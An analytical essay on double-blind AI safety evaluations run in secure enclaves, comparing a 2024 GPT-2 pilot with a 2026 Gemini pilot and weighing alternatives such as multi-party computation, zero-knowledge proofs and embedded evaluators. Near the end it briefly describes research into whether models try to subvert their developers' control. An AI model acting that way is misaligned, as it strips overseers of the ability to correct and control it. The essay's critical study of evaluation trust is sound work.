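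The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The 71 seconds are a poor guide to the speed of a serious test, because GPT-2 is tiny and Trask and colleagues attribute the delay to immature software. The other 27 minutes are more informative. Review takes longer when there is more code, but not when there are more questions, so one approval could cover five questions or 12,000. But these reviewers had an easy job, since neither side had hidden any code and a mistake would have exposed nothing. The figure also leaves out the time each organisation spent getting permission to take part. Trask and colleagues had planned to assess that burden but give no number for it.

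### A proprietary model on Google's cloud

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the second pilot on Google's behalf on 27 August. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined, AVERI tested it first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, written to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

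MLCommons had already used Google's enclaves to evaluate encrypted medical imaging models through MedPerf, its platform for testing medical AI. In their 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues claim only to be the first to use the technology to protect one organisation's leading proprietary model and another's closed benchmark at the same time.

MLCommons' questions came from its AILuminate benchmark's reserve set of prompts, which no model had ever processed. They covered cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The writers worked under strict non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share the prompts widely even within the working groups that set the marking criteria.

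The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU. Google streamed the model's weights into the enclave during startup, and AVERI encrypted the prompts before sending them. Google's model server produced the answers. AVERI then decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them.

A diagram in the paper shows only aggregate figures leaving the enclave, but AVERI's staff could not have judged the answers without receiving the full text. Google gave up little by allowing this. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) lists a price of $0.40 per million output tokens, so any customer could already buy the model's answers cheaply. The answers would have been more sensitive if Google had removed the model's safeguards for the test, but Trask and colleagues do not say that it did.

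The model was also a cautious choice. Kilpatrick and Gleicher introduced it as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family, and it was 13 months old when Google announced the pilot. Its weights were trade secrets, but not the ones a thief would most want. They stayed in Google's cloud throughout, so the pilot provides little evidence that a developer would send its weights to a machine it doesn't control.

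The evaluators risked more, because prompts that no model has seen are hard to replace. MLCommons gave its prompts to AVERI, which sent them to a server belonging to the company under test.

### No scores and no model version

Isaac and colleagues direct readers to the technical paper for the pilot's findings, but that paper contains no scores. Trask and colleagues do not report how many prompts AVERI used or how many of the answers its staff considered harmful. They describe the Singapore test in even less detail and do not say who read the answers.

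A paper about a method doesn't have to include a safety score, but without one, nobody can compare the enclave's results with those of an ordinary test. The pilot also differed from the official AILuminate test, which, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, uses 12,000 private prompts in each language and a tuned group of AI models to mark the answers. AVERI used only a selection of reserve prompts, and people marked the answers. If each answer took a minute to read, 12,000 answers would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. To run the official test with an enclave, an evaluator would need to put the marking models inside it or run them on its own machines after decrypting the answers.

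The paper also calls the benchmark AIRR 1.0 in one place and AIRR 1.4 in another. AIRR is MLCommons' abbreviation for AI Risk and Reliability. If the hazard definitions or marking criteria changed between those versions, a reader who later obtained the score would need to know which version AVERI's staff had used.

The larger omission for assurance 4 is that Trask and colleagues report no check that the weights in the enclave matched those customers were using. They publish no hash of the weights and do not say which release they tested. The model's name alone doesn't identify the release, because Google's *Continuing to bring you our latest models* announced an improved Flash-Lite after the stable version of July 2025. Trask and colleagues also do not report whether the enclave included the public service's system prompt and safety filters. The pilot could therefore have tested a version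 of the service that no customer used.

### Where the pilot departed from its own design

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in which neither side needs to trust the other's hidden code or the other's check of the enclave. They disclose where the pilot did not follow it.

| Part of the arrangement | Proposed procedure | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden code | It may call only functions on the allow-list | Some of Google's code could be neither inspected nor allow-listed |
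| Operating system in the enclave | Anyone can rebuild it and get the same hash | Outsiders could not, because each build requires Google's private signing keys |
| Attestation report | Each party verifies it independently | Google's services signed and verified it |

The first departure is from the allow-list, which requires the developer to build its hidden code from public library functions. Gemini's code also uses proprietary functions, and the team decided that replacing them all would take too much engineering for this project. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues do not say whether Singapore's institute did the same. The prompts at risk in AVERI's test belonged to MLCommons, which presumably also knew, since two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

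The uninspected code had to read the prompts to answer them, and it could have sent them to Google if it could reach the network. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so it did not need a network connection. Trask and colleagues do not explain what, if anything, prevented it from opening one.

The uninspected code could also have swapped dangerous answers for refusals, and AVERI would then have marked those refusals as safe. Nothing suggests that Google did this, and it would have had little reason to in a pilot with no published score. The incentive would be much stronger in a test that decided whether a model could go on sale.

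The operating system is a smaller problem because Google publishes its source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated its build process. An evaluator still has to trust that Google built the measured file from that source.

### Google as developer, operator and verifier

The two pilots divided the work among different companies.

| Role | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
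| Supplied the model | Anthropic (GPT-2 as a stand-in) | Google DeepMind |
| Supplied the questions | UK institute (public data as a stand-in) | MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Ran the server | Microsoft | Google |
| Made the processor | AMD | Intel |
| Made the GPU | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Verified the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Wrote the software that handles approval | OpenMined | OpenMined |

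Microsoft was both operator and verifier in the 2024 pilot, so Anthropic and the institute had to trust it in both roles. But Microsoft had supplied neither the model nor the questions, so it had little reason to favour either side. Trask and colleagues noted at the time that anyone the parties trusted could run the verification service.

In the 2026 pilot, Google had every role that Microsoft had in 2024, and it was also the developer. This undermines the main argument for trusting the enclave, that the cloud company has too little incentive to collude with the chip manufacturer. Google's own model was being tested, and if the evaluator relied on Google's verdict, Google could have cheated without Intel's help.

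The software in the 2026 enclave included NVIDIA's kit for checking a GPU's attestation. Trask and colleagues do not explain who used it or how they linked the GPU's attestation to the processor's, so it's unclear how much this check reduced the evaluators' reliance on Google.

The participants give different accounts of what the pilot achieved. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts," while OpenMined claims only that Google DeepMind was unable to see the prompts and responses. OpenMined's narrower claim is easier to support, because a DeepMind researcher probably has no way to inspect a Google Cloud enclave or alter the attestation service, but Google as a whole runs both. Trask and colleagues are more careful when they discuss the pilot, writing of "minimizing the danger" to trade secrets and the benchmark.

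Public information about the pilot comes mainly from its participants. Besides Google and OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons published posts about it. Half of the technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. The first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. These ties don't show that anything in the paper is wrong, and the authors disclose facts that weaken their case. But the paper mentions no outside security review of the setup, and a successful run would not have revealed faults like those Trail of Bits found at WhatsApp.

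### Both pilots against the five assurances

The table below applies the five assurances to both pilots. For 2026, it covers only AVERI's test, because Trask and colleagues give few details of Singapore's.

| Assurance | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights do not leave | Untested, since GPT-2 is public | Yes, on Google's own servers |
| 2. Code and architecture stay hidden | No, the architecture was fully visible | Largely, because Google left some code out of the check |
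| 3. Questions and methods stay hidden | Untested for the questions, which were public. Both sides could read the test code | Probably hidden from Google's model researchers, but from Google as a company only on its word |
| 4. Model tested is the one deployed | Not part of the pilot | Only on Google's word |
| 5. Results complete and unaltered | Both sides approved all the code and had a log, but only one researcher received the result | AVERI had the answers but could not rule out interference by hidden code |

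In the 2024 pilot, both sides could see exactly how the enclave would produce the result because the developer hid nothing. In the 2026 pilot, Google kept its code private, so the evaluator lost some of its ability to check for leaks and altered answers. The allow-list is supposed to let the developer hide its code without that loss, but neither pilot showed it working on a complete proprietary model.

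The 2026 paper does give away a little about the architecture, through its description of the hardware. The GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. If the whole model fitted in that memory at 2 bytes per parameter, it could have had at most

80 × 10⁹ / 2 = 40 billion parameters.

This is only a rough guide to the model's size, which could have been larger if Google stored each parameter in less space or kept part of the model in the processor's memory. Google evidently did not mind publishing this information for a cheap, older model, but a developer might be more protective of the size of its newest one.

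Trask and colleagues also do not report who launched the enclave, which leaves a gap under assurance 5. Whoever launched it could switch it off, and the paper describes no public record of unfinished runs. This hardly mattered in a demonstration, but it would matter a great deal if the result determined whether the model passed.

### Whether the 2026 pilot improves on a contract

Isaac and colleagues at Google write that contracts and promises not to log have long kept outside evaluators' test prompts confidential, and that cryptographic safeguards strengthen this protection. OpenMined argues more strongly for change, saying that every earlier evaluation of a proprietary model left one side exposed. Bucknall and colleagues had similarly argued in 2025 that existing methods protected evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

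The participants' case is strongest for accidental leaks. In the pilot, the prompts went to a separate machine that was to shut down after the test, rather than through the servers that handle customers' requests. Google's uninspected software might have written the prompts to disk, but Trask and colleagues explain that the enclave encrypts such data with keys that exist only in its protected memory. A forgotten feature, such as an automatic error report, could still have sent a prompt over the network. An evaluator could greatly reduce that danger by checking the enclave's network rules, even without reading Google's code.

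The pilot also gives some protection against a dishonest employee, who would have to change the approved software without altering its measurements, interfere with Google's verification service, or attack the hardware.

If Google's managers had decided to read the prompts, the enclave would have added very little protection beyond their promise not to. A contract gives the evaluator a legal claim if it can prove a breach, so it would be unwise to give up the contract even with an enclave. The enclave does make a leak harder to excuse, because it would more likely be planned than a leak through an ordinary interface, which a developer can plausibly blame on a logging mistake.

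Google's wider ambitions are therefore harder to justify than the pilot. Isaac and colleagues suggest that the method will be especially useful for cybersecurity tests and for government bodies, which could test models "without compromising data sovereignty or security". But a government institute may worry that a foreign company, or the authorities with power over it, will read its most sensitive questions, and this is the threat that the setup handles worst. Singapore's institute was willing to take part with its questions about harmful content, but that doesn't show that it would send Google a test on attacking Singapore's own networks.

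The pilot's arrangement is clearly better for questions that an evaluator would otherwise send through an ordinary interface. The two sides can keep the same contract, and the prompts are much less likely to leak by accident. An evaluator that has so far refused to send its questions to Google should ask for more than AVERI received, starting with its own check of the attestation report.

Evaluators may find it hard to insist on inspecting code. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they have less power than AI companies and possible conflicts of interest, because no uniform rules govern their work. Google and five other companies signed a pledge in September 2026 to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge is voluntary. AVERI may have had good reasons to accept uninspected code in a first trial, and nothing suggests that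 Google pressed it to. In a test with commercial consequences, however, an evaluator that refused to accept uninspected code could lose access to the model.

### The cost of review and approval

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than the speed of the hardware. The evidence about people's time is good. In the 2024 pilot, work done by people took up almost all of the 28 minutes, even though they had no secrets to protect. In 2026 OpenMined thanked Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the pilot. Trask and colleagues do not report how many hours anyone spent, so we can't tell whether the process became faster between the pilots.

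The running costs, by contrast, would be tiny for a model like this one. Suppose that an evaluator put all 12,000 private AILuminate prompts to Flash-Lite and each answer was 500 tokens long. At the public price, the answers would cost

6 million tokens × $0.40 per million = $2.40.

An enclave costs more because the evaluator has to rent a whole GPU, but even a bill 100 times as high would be much less than the cost of one day of legal work.

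A thorough security review can take months. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's Private AI Compute from April to September, using 100 person-days. Its consultants spent 20 of those days on the library that sets up secure connections and on attestation between two parts of the system, 44 on other components, including the servers that receive users' requests, and 15 on the public summary. Private AI Compute serves the public and is more complicated than a temporary test machine, so reviewing the setup for a double-blind evaluation should take less work. But the reviewers would also have to examine the developer's inference code and the evaluator's test code, which may be new each time.

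Repeated use would spread the cost. If the shared software takes F days to review and each test adds v days, the average cost of n tests is

F/n + v.

If F is 100 days and v is 2, a single test would take 102 days of work, while ten tests would take an average of 12 days each. The saving depends on not changing the shared software. If a developer rewrote its inference code for every new model, much of the work would move from F to v. Security updates to the enclave would also require some review.

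The participants want this checking to be much simpler. People on the 2024 call said the process exposed too much technical detail and mentioned the lock icon that browsers display for a secure website. Trask and colleagues adopted the idea in 2026 as a long-term goal. An icon would save time, but it could only display some verifier's verdict. In the 2026 pilot, a lock on AVERI's screen would have meant that Google had approved its own machine.

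Hardware may also still limit the method. Both reports cite earlier work for a slowdown of less than 5%, and neither pilot measured it. Pour Demain's figure of 6.7% for a much larger open model suggests that this is roughly right for ordinary use. But both pilots used a model small enough for one H100, and the largest models need many GPUs working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections between machines. They warned in their 2024 report that this would create a new kind of leak, because the timing of messages between the GPUs could reveal proprietary details of the model even if nobody could read the messages.

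## Ways to reduce what each side must trust

In the 2026 pilot, Google supplied the model, ran the server, built the operating system and verified the attestation report. The parties could give most of that work to somebody else and keep the basic enclave design. Some changes would cost very little, but others would require a guarded room and staff from both sides.

| Change | Whom the parties no longer have to trust | Whom they still have to trust | Main cost |
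|---|---|---|---|
| Each party checks the report independently | The operator's verification service | Chip vendors | Specialist work on each new setup |
| Anyone can rebuild all the software | Whoever compiled it | Chip vendors, for their closed firmware | Engineering by the host |
| Neither party hosts the machine | The other party, as host | The new host and its staff | Moving the model to unfamiliar machines |
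| The host proves where the machine is | Anyone with a key stolen from an outside machine | The host and whoever keeps its list of machines | Keeping the list accurate |
| Both parties guard the machine | Any one party alone with the hardware | Both sets of guards, and chip vendors | Staff, inspections and spare servers |

### Independent checks and rebuilds

Independent verification is the easiest improvement to make. An evaluator using Google's Confidential Space could have Intel, rather than Google, check the enclave's attestation report. The evaluator already relies on Intel to certify the chip, so this would remove one company it must trust without adding another. Intel's check would not detect a report signed with a stolen key.

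Rebuilding the whole stack would take more work. Google could make Confidential Space's operating system reproducible by publishing its signatures separately. Anyone could then attach them to their own build and compare the hashes. The chip's firmware would still be closed, and only the chip's vendor could open it to inspection.

An evaluator running one short test lacks the resources to rebuild and review everything, but a public body could do it once for many evaluators. In a step toward this, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announces that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will do joint research on evaluations that keep data, models or benchmarks confidential. The research will inform voluntary standards, but the agreement does not make CAISI a verifier. If CAISI did publish reference values, evaluators would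 have to trust it, but anyone who repeated the build could catch a false value.

### A neutral host in a known place

The 2024 pilot already had a neutral host, Microsoft. A developer might find it harder to use a neutral host for its newest model, which may depend on custom software or chips that the host doesn't have. Adapting the model would take engineering time and could change its answers slightly.

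The parties could make bribery harder by agreeing on five acceptable data centres and drawing one at random shortly before the test. A thief with an accomplice in one of them would then have a 20% chance of the test being run there. But the developer would have to prepare its model for all five, and more people would handle the encrypted weights.

A neutral host protects the questions only if they go to its building. Someone with a stolen key could sign a report for a computer anywhere. The host can guard against this by publishing a list that identifies each chip it installs, as Meta did for WhatsApp. The parties would then reject a report from any other chip, so a forger would need the key of a listed chip.

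Timing can provide a rough check on location. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a fresh challenge within one millisecond, whoever holds its key is at most

300 km/ms × 1 ms / 2 = 150 km

away. That rules out a computer on another continent but not one across the street. It also locates the key and not the chip, so a forger could put an ordinary computer with a stolen key near the data centre. The list and the building's guards therefore do most of the work. If the developer is the host, proof that the server is in the developer's own building gives the evaluator very little comfort.

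### Joint custody and nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the detailed measurements would reveal how the host country builds its warheads. The two sides can put the detector behind an information barrier, which compares the measurements with agreed limits and displays only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

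The host must be sure that the instrument doesn't store or transmit the measurements. The inspector must be sure that it is genuine, since a hidden switch could turn the light green for an empty container. Neither side will trust an instrument that the other has had sole access to. The inspector also can't take it away to examine afterwards, because it might still contain the secret.

One solution in warhead inspections is to build several identical instruments and pick one at random for the measurement. The inspector takes some of the others apart, which is safe because they have never been near a warhead.

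A double-blind evaluation could use the same method. The limit on what leaves the enclave already works like an information barrier. Attestation is supposed to show that the machine is genuine, but it depends on a key that the host might have stolen, so the parties would examine the hardware as well. Suppose they buy ten identical servers, draw one for the test and let the evaluator dismantle five of the other nine. If the developer had tampered with one of the ten, the chance that the test would use it is 10%. The chance that the evaluator would dismantle it is

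9/10 × 5/9 = 50%.

Tampering with more servers would make discovery more likely. The parties can also open the chosen server together and look for an interposer. They would dismantle it mainly to find altered chips.

They would then seal the server and put it in a room with two locks, one for each party, and cameras that both can watch. With one guard from each side on duty around the clock, a three-day test would take 18 eight-hour shifts. That is much less than the 100 person-days NCC Group spent on Private AI Compute, though somebody would also have to prepare the room and inspect the servers. Afterwards, the parties could destroy the storage drives together.

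Joint custody would protect well against attacks like TEE.fail, because neither party could be alone with the machine long enough to carry one out. It wouldn't stop a software attack over the network or a back door installed by the chip vendor. Either party could also try to bribe the other's guards.

Guarding the test server doesn't show which model customers get. Weapons inspectors similarly worry that the object in the container may not have come from the real arsenal, and one remedy is to choose it from among deployed weapons. An evaluator could likewise pick a production server at random and have the agreed program hash its loaded weights while both sides watched. The hash would be good evidence of what that server was running that day, but guarding every production server as the test server is guarded would be far too expensive.

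### Computing on shares

The alternatives to an enclave rely on cryptography or on people. The table compares them with the five assurances.

| Assurance | Secure multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Trusted third party | Evaluators inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights do not leave | Yes, apart from what the answers reveal | Yes, apart from what the answers reveal | Only on the third party's word | They stay on the developer's servers |
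| 2. Code and architecture stay hidden | No, both sides know the architecture | Usually not, since the proof concerns a known program | Only on the third party's word | Only by contract, for whatever the evaluators see |
| 3. Questions and methods stay hidden | Yes, if the evaluator marks the answers itself | No, the developer reads the questions | Only on the third party's word | No, if the test runs on the developer's machines |
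| 4. Model tested is the one deployed | No | Yes, for each customer answer that comes with a proof | No, unless it can inspect production | Possibly, if they can inspect production |
| 5. Results complete and unaltered | Only with protection against cheating | Proven answers are unaltered, but runs could be missing | Only on the third party's word | Depends on the records they see and can publish |

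Secure multi-party computation avoids the need for a trusted machine. Each party splits its secret into two random-looking shares and gives one to the other party. Suppose the developer has a weight w = 7, the evaluator has an input x = 3, and they do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. The developer could keep 62 and send 45, since 62 + 45 = 107, which becomes 07. The evaluator learns nothing about the weight from the 45, because that share is equally likely for any weight.

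To add two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. Multiplication takes more work. In a common method, the parties begin with shares of three numbers a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = a·b. They reveal the differences d = w − a and e = x − b, which are meaningless to anyone who doesn't know a and b. Then

w·x = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

With a = 50 and b = 20, the differences are 57 and 83, c is 0, and the sum is 0 + 40 + 50 + 31 = 121, which becomes 21, or 7 × 3. The parties calculate this on their shares, so neither sees w·x until they combine their results. A third party can supply a, b and c, but both sides must then trust it not to reveal them. The two parties can instead create the numbers together, but this is slower.

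Secure multi-party computation is slow for language models because they need billions of multiplications, which require many calculations and messages. In TRUCE (2024), Rajore and colleagues found that it took between about 230 and 1,400 times as long as an enclave for the four models they tested. The largest ratio was for Airavata, a Hindi language model. The complete Llama 2 test, with 5,153 samples, would take about 17.6 hours with secure multi-party computation and less than five minutes in an enclave.

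Those samples didn't require long answers. Writing text takes another pass through the model for each token. If every pass took as long as one of the Llama 2 samples, the 6 million tokens in the earlier 12,000-prompt example would take

6 × 10⁶ × 12.3 seconds ≈ 2.3 years.

Software can avoid repeating some of this work, and the parties could use many machines at once. Rajore and colleagues also note that each new generation of methods has needed less traffic. But the largest models have trillions of parameters, far more than Llama 2's seven billion. Many large models also save time by using only some of their parameters for each token. The developer would learn something about the question from seeing which ones were used, so the parties would have to run all of them or add steps to hide the choice.

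The fastest cryptographic systems assume that both parties follow the protocol and only try to learn from the messages they receive. That assumption is hard to make when two organisations are using cryptography because they distrust each other. Slower systems detect or prevent departures from the protocol, but even those can't stop the developer from entering the weights of a more cautious model than the one being evaluated. In a two-party protocol, whoever learns the result first may also be able to quit before the other party learns it.

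### Proving an answer without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the developer first publishes a commitment C to its weights. The evaluator sends a question x and gets back an answer y with a proof of the statement

"I know weights W such that H(W) = C and F(W, x) = y",

where F is the program that runs the model. Checking the proof takes far less work than producing it and doesn't require trust in the developer's hardware or a chip vendor's signature. Because the evaluator knows F, the developer also can't add a hidden step that replaces dangerous answers with refusals, as it could under an allow-list.

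The developer has to read x to answer it, so this protects the weights but not the questions. Bucknall and colleagues found that two proposals for audits with zero-knowledge proofs both assumed that the developer could see the whole audit. They suggested that cryptography might one day prove that an interface isn't logging an evaluator's questions, but knew of no work on this. Such a proof looks very difficult, because proving that a computer did one calculation doesn't show that it did nothing else.

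Producing the proof is also slow. If it made the model 1,000 times slower, in line with Gloria Z's estimate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours to prove. To save time, the developer could commit to all 12,000 answers, after which the evaluator would pick 300 at random for the developer to prove. That would take about 35 days on one machine, or about a day on 35 machines. Checking 300 answers would usually catch a developer that had falsified 1% of the full set.

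These spot checks would be more useful in production, where the developer sees users' questions anyway. Customers could demand proofs that a few of their answers came from the weights identified in the evaluator's report. The evaluator would still need an enclave or multi-party computation to keep its own questions secret.

### Giving both secrets to a third party

A neutral organisation could receive the weights and the questions, run the test on ordinary computers, report the score and delete everything. This works like escrow, in which a third party holds a buyer's money and a seller's goods until both have met their obligations. Competition websites already test people's models on hidden data, but those models are seldom as valuable to a thief as a leading developer's.

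The third party's machines would need no special cryptography, and the model would run at full speed. The two sides would no longer have to trust each other, but both would have to trust the third party completely, and neither could prove that it had deleted its copies. If it worked for ten developers, one break-in might expose all of their weights. Running the tests in an enclave on the third party's computers would protect against many careless or dishonest employees, but not against one with physical access and control of the operating system.

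Bucknall and colleagues also see a political difficulty, since developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. A developer might be more willing to let the third party send an inspector to the developer's data centre to watch the test and take responsibility for deleting the logs. The weights would then stay where they are, but the evaluator would depend on the inspector to notice anything the developer's staff had hidden.

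A third party can also check that the evaluator's questions are good. In a scheme from Rajore and colleagues, the evaluator commits to each question separately, and an auditor picks 100 at random to read. If at least 5% of the questions were bad, the auditor would have at most about a 0.6% chance of seeing only good ones. The audit exposes less than 1% of a 12,000-question benchmark, but half of a 200-question one. The evaluator could still show the auditor good questions and use different ones in the test. An enclave can prevent this by checking the questions against the commitments before running them.

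Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that a public body could accredit evaluators. A developer could then rely on that body's assessment of an evaluator's competence and security instead of judging for itself. This would add another organisation to trust, but that organisation would never handle the weights.

### Evaluators who work inside the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's, including the chance to observe training and speak with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

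Evaluators embedded at a developer can investigate questions that testing a model in an enclave cannot answer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether models have tried to do so when OpenAI's own staff used them. This requires training records and logs of internal use. An evaluator with only the finished model could at best look for signs of the same behaviour in its answers.

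OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo and three other organisations, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the evaluation, assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models.

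Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for six weeks of work on a handful of models, at least one of them internal. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

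Transluce controls the rest of its report, takes no payment from OpenAI, and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. This helps protect against a misleading report, but it doesn't keep an evaluator's questions secret. Transluce can use some of its own tests, but OpenAI provides the on-site devices and infrastructure. An evaluator with a private benchmark would therefore again have to rely on a promise that OpenAI won't log it.

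Transluce itself says the access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with people it hasn't already approved and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

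Access is of limited use unless evaluators have time to study what it reveals. Before these agreements, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers' report also acknowledged this limitation.

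The developer takes a risk too, because people can remember what they read, and no enclave can limit how much they remember. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who say Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A developer that watches its evaluators closely would learn their methods, and employees might speak less freely.

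Reuters' sources also said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same conflict, in which the details a developer most wants to hide may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk.

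Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

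Beers and Toner observe that OpenMined's early projects let the model's owner approve or refuse every research question. They recommend legislation that would require owners to accept important research. A similar law could strengthen the position of embedded evaluators, whose access currently depends on the developer's consent.

Embedded evaluators could also fill some of the gaps in an enclave test. With enough access, they could read the inference code that AVERI had to accept uninspected, or compare hashes of the weights on production servers with those in the test record. The secret questions would go only to the enclave, and a different organisation could write them, so the embedded evaluators would have none to leak. OpenAI's first agreements focus on alignment and safeguards, so the parties would probably have to negotiate these checks separately.
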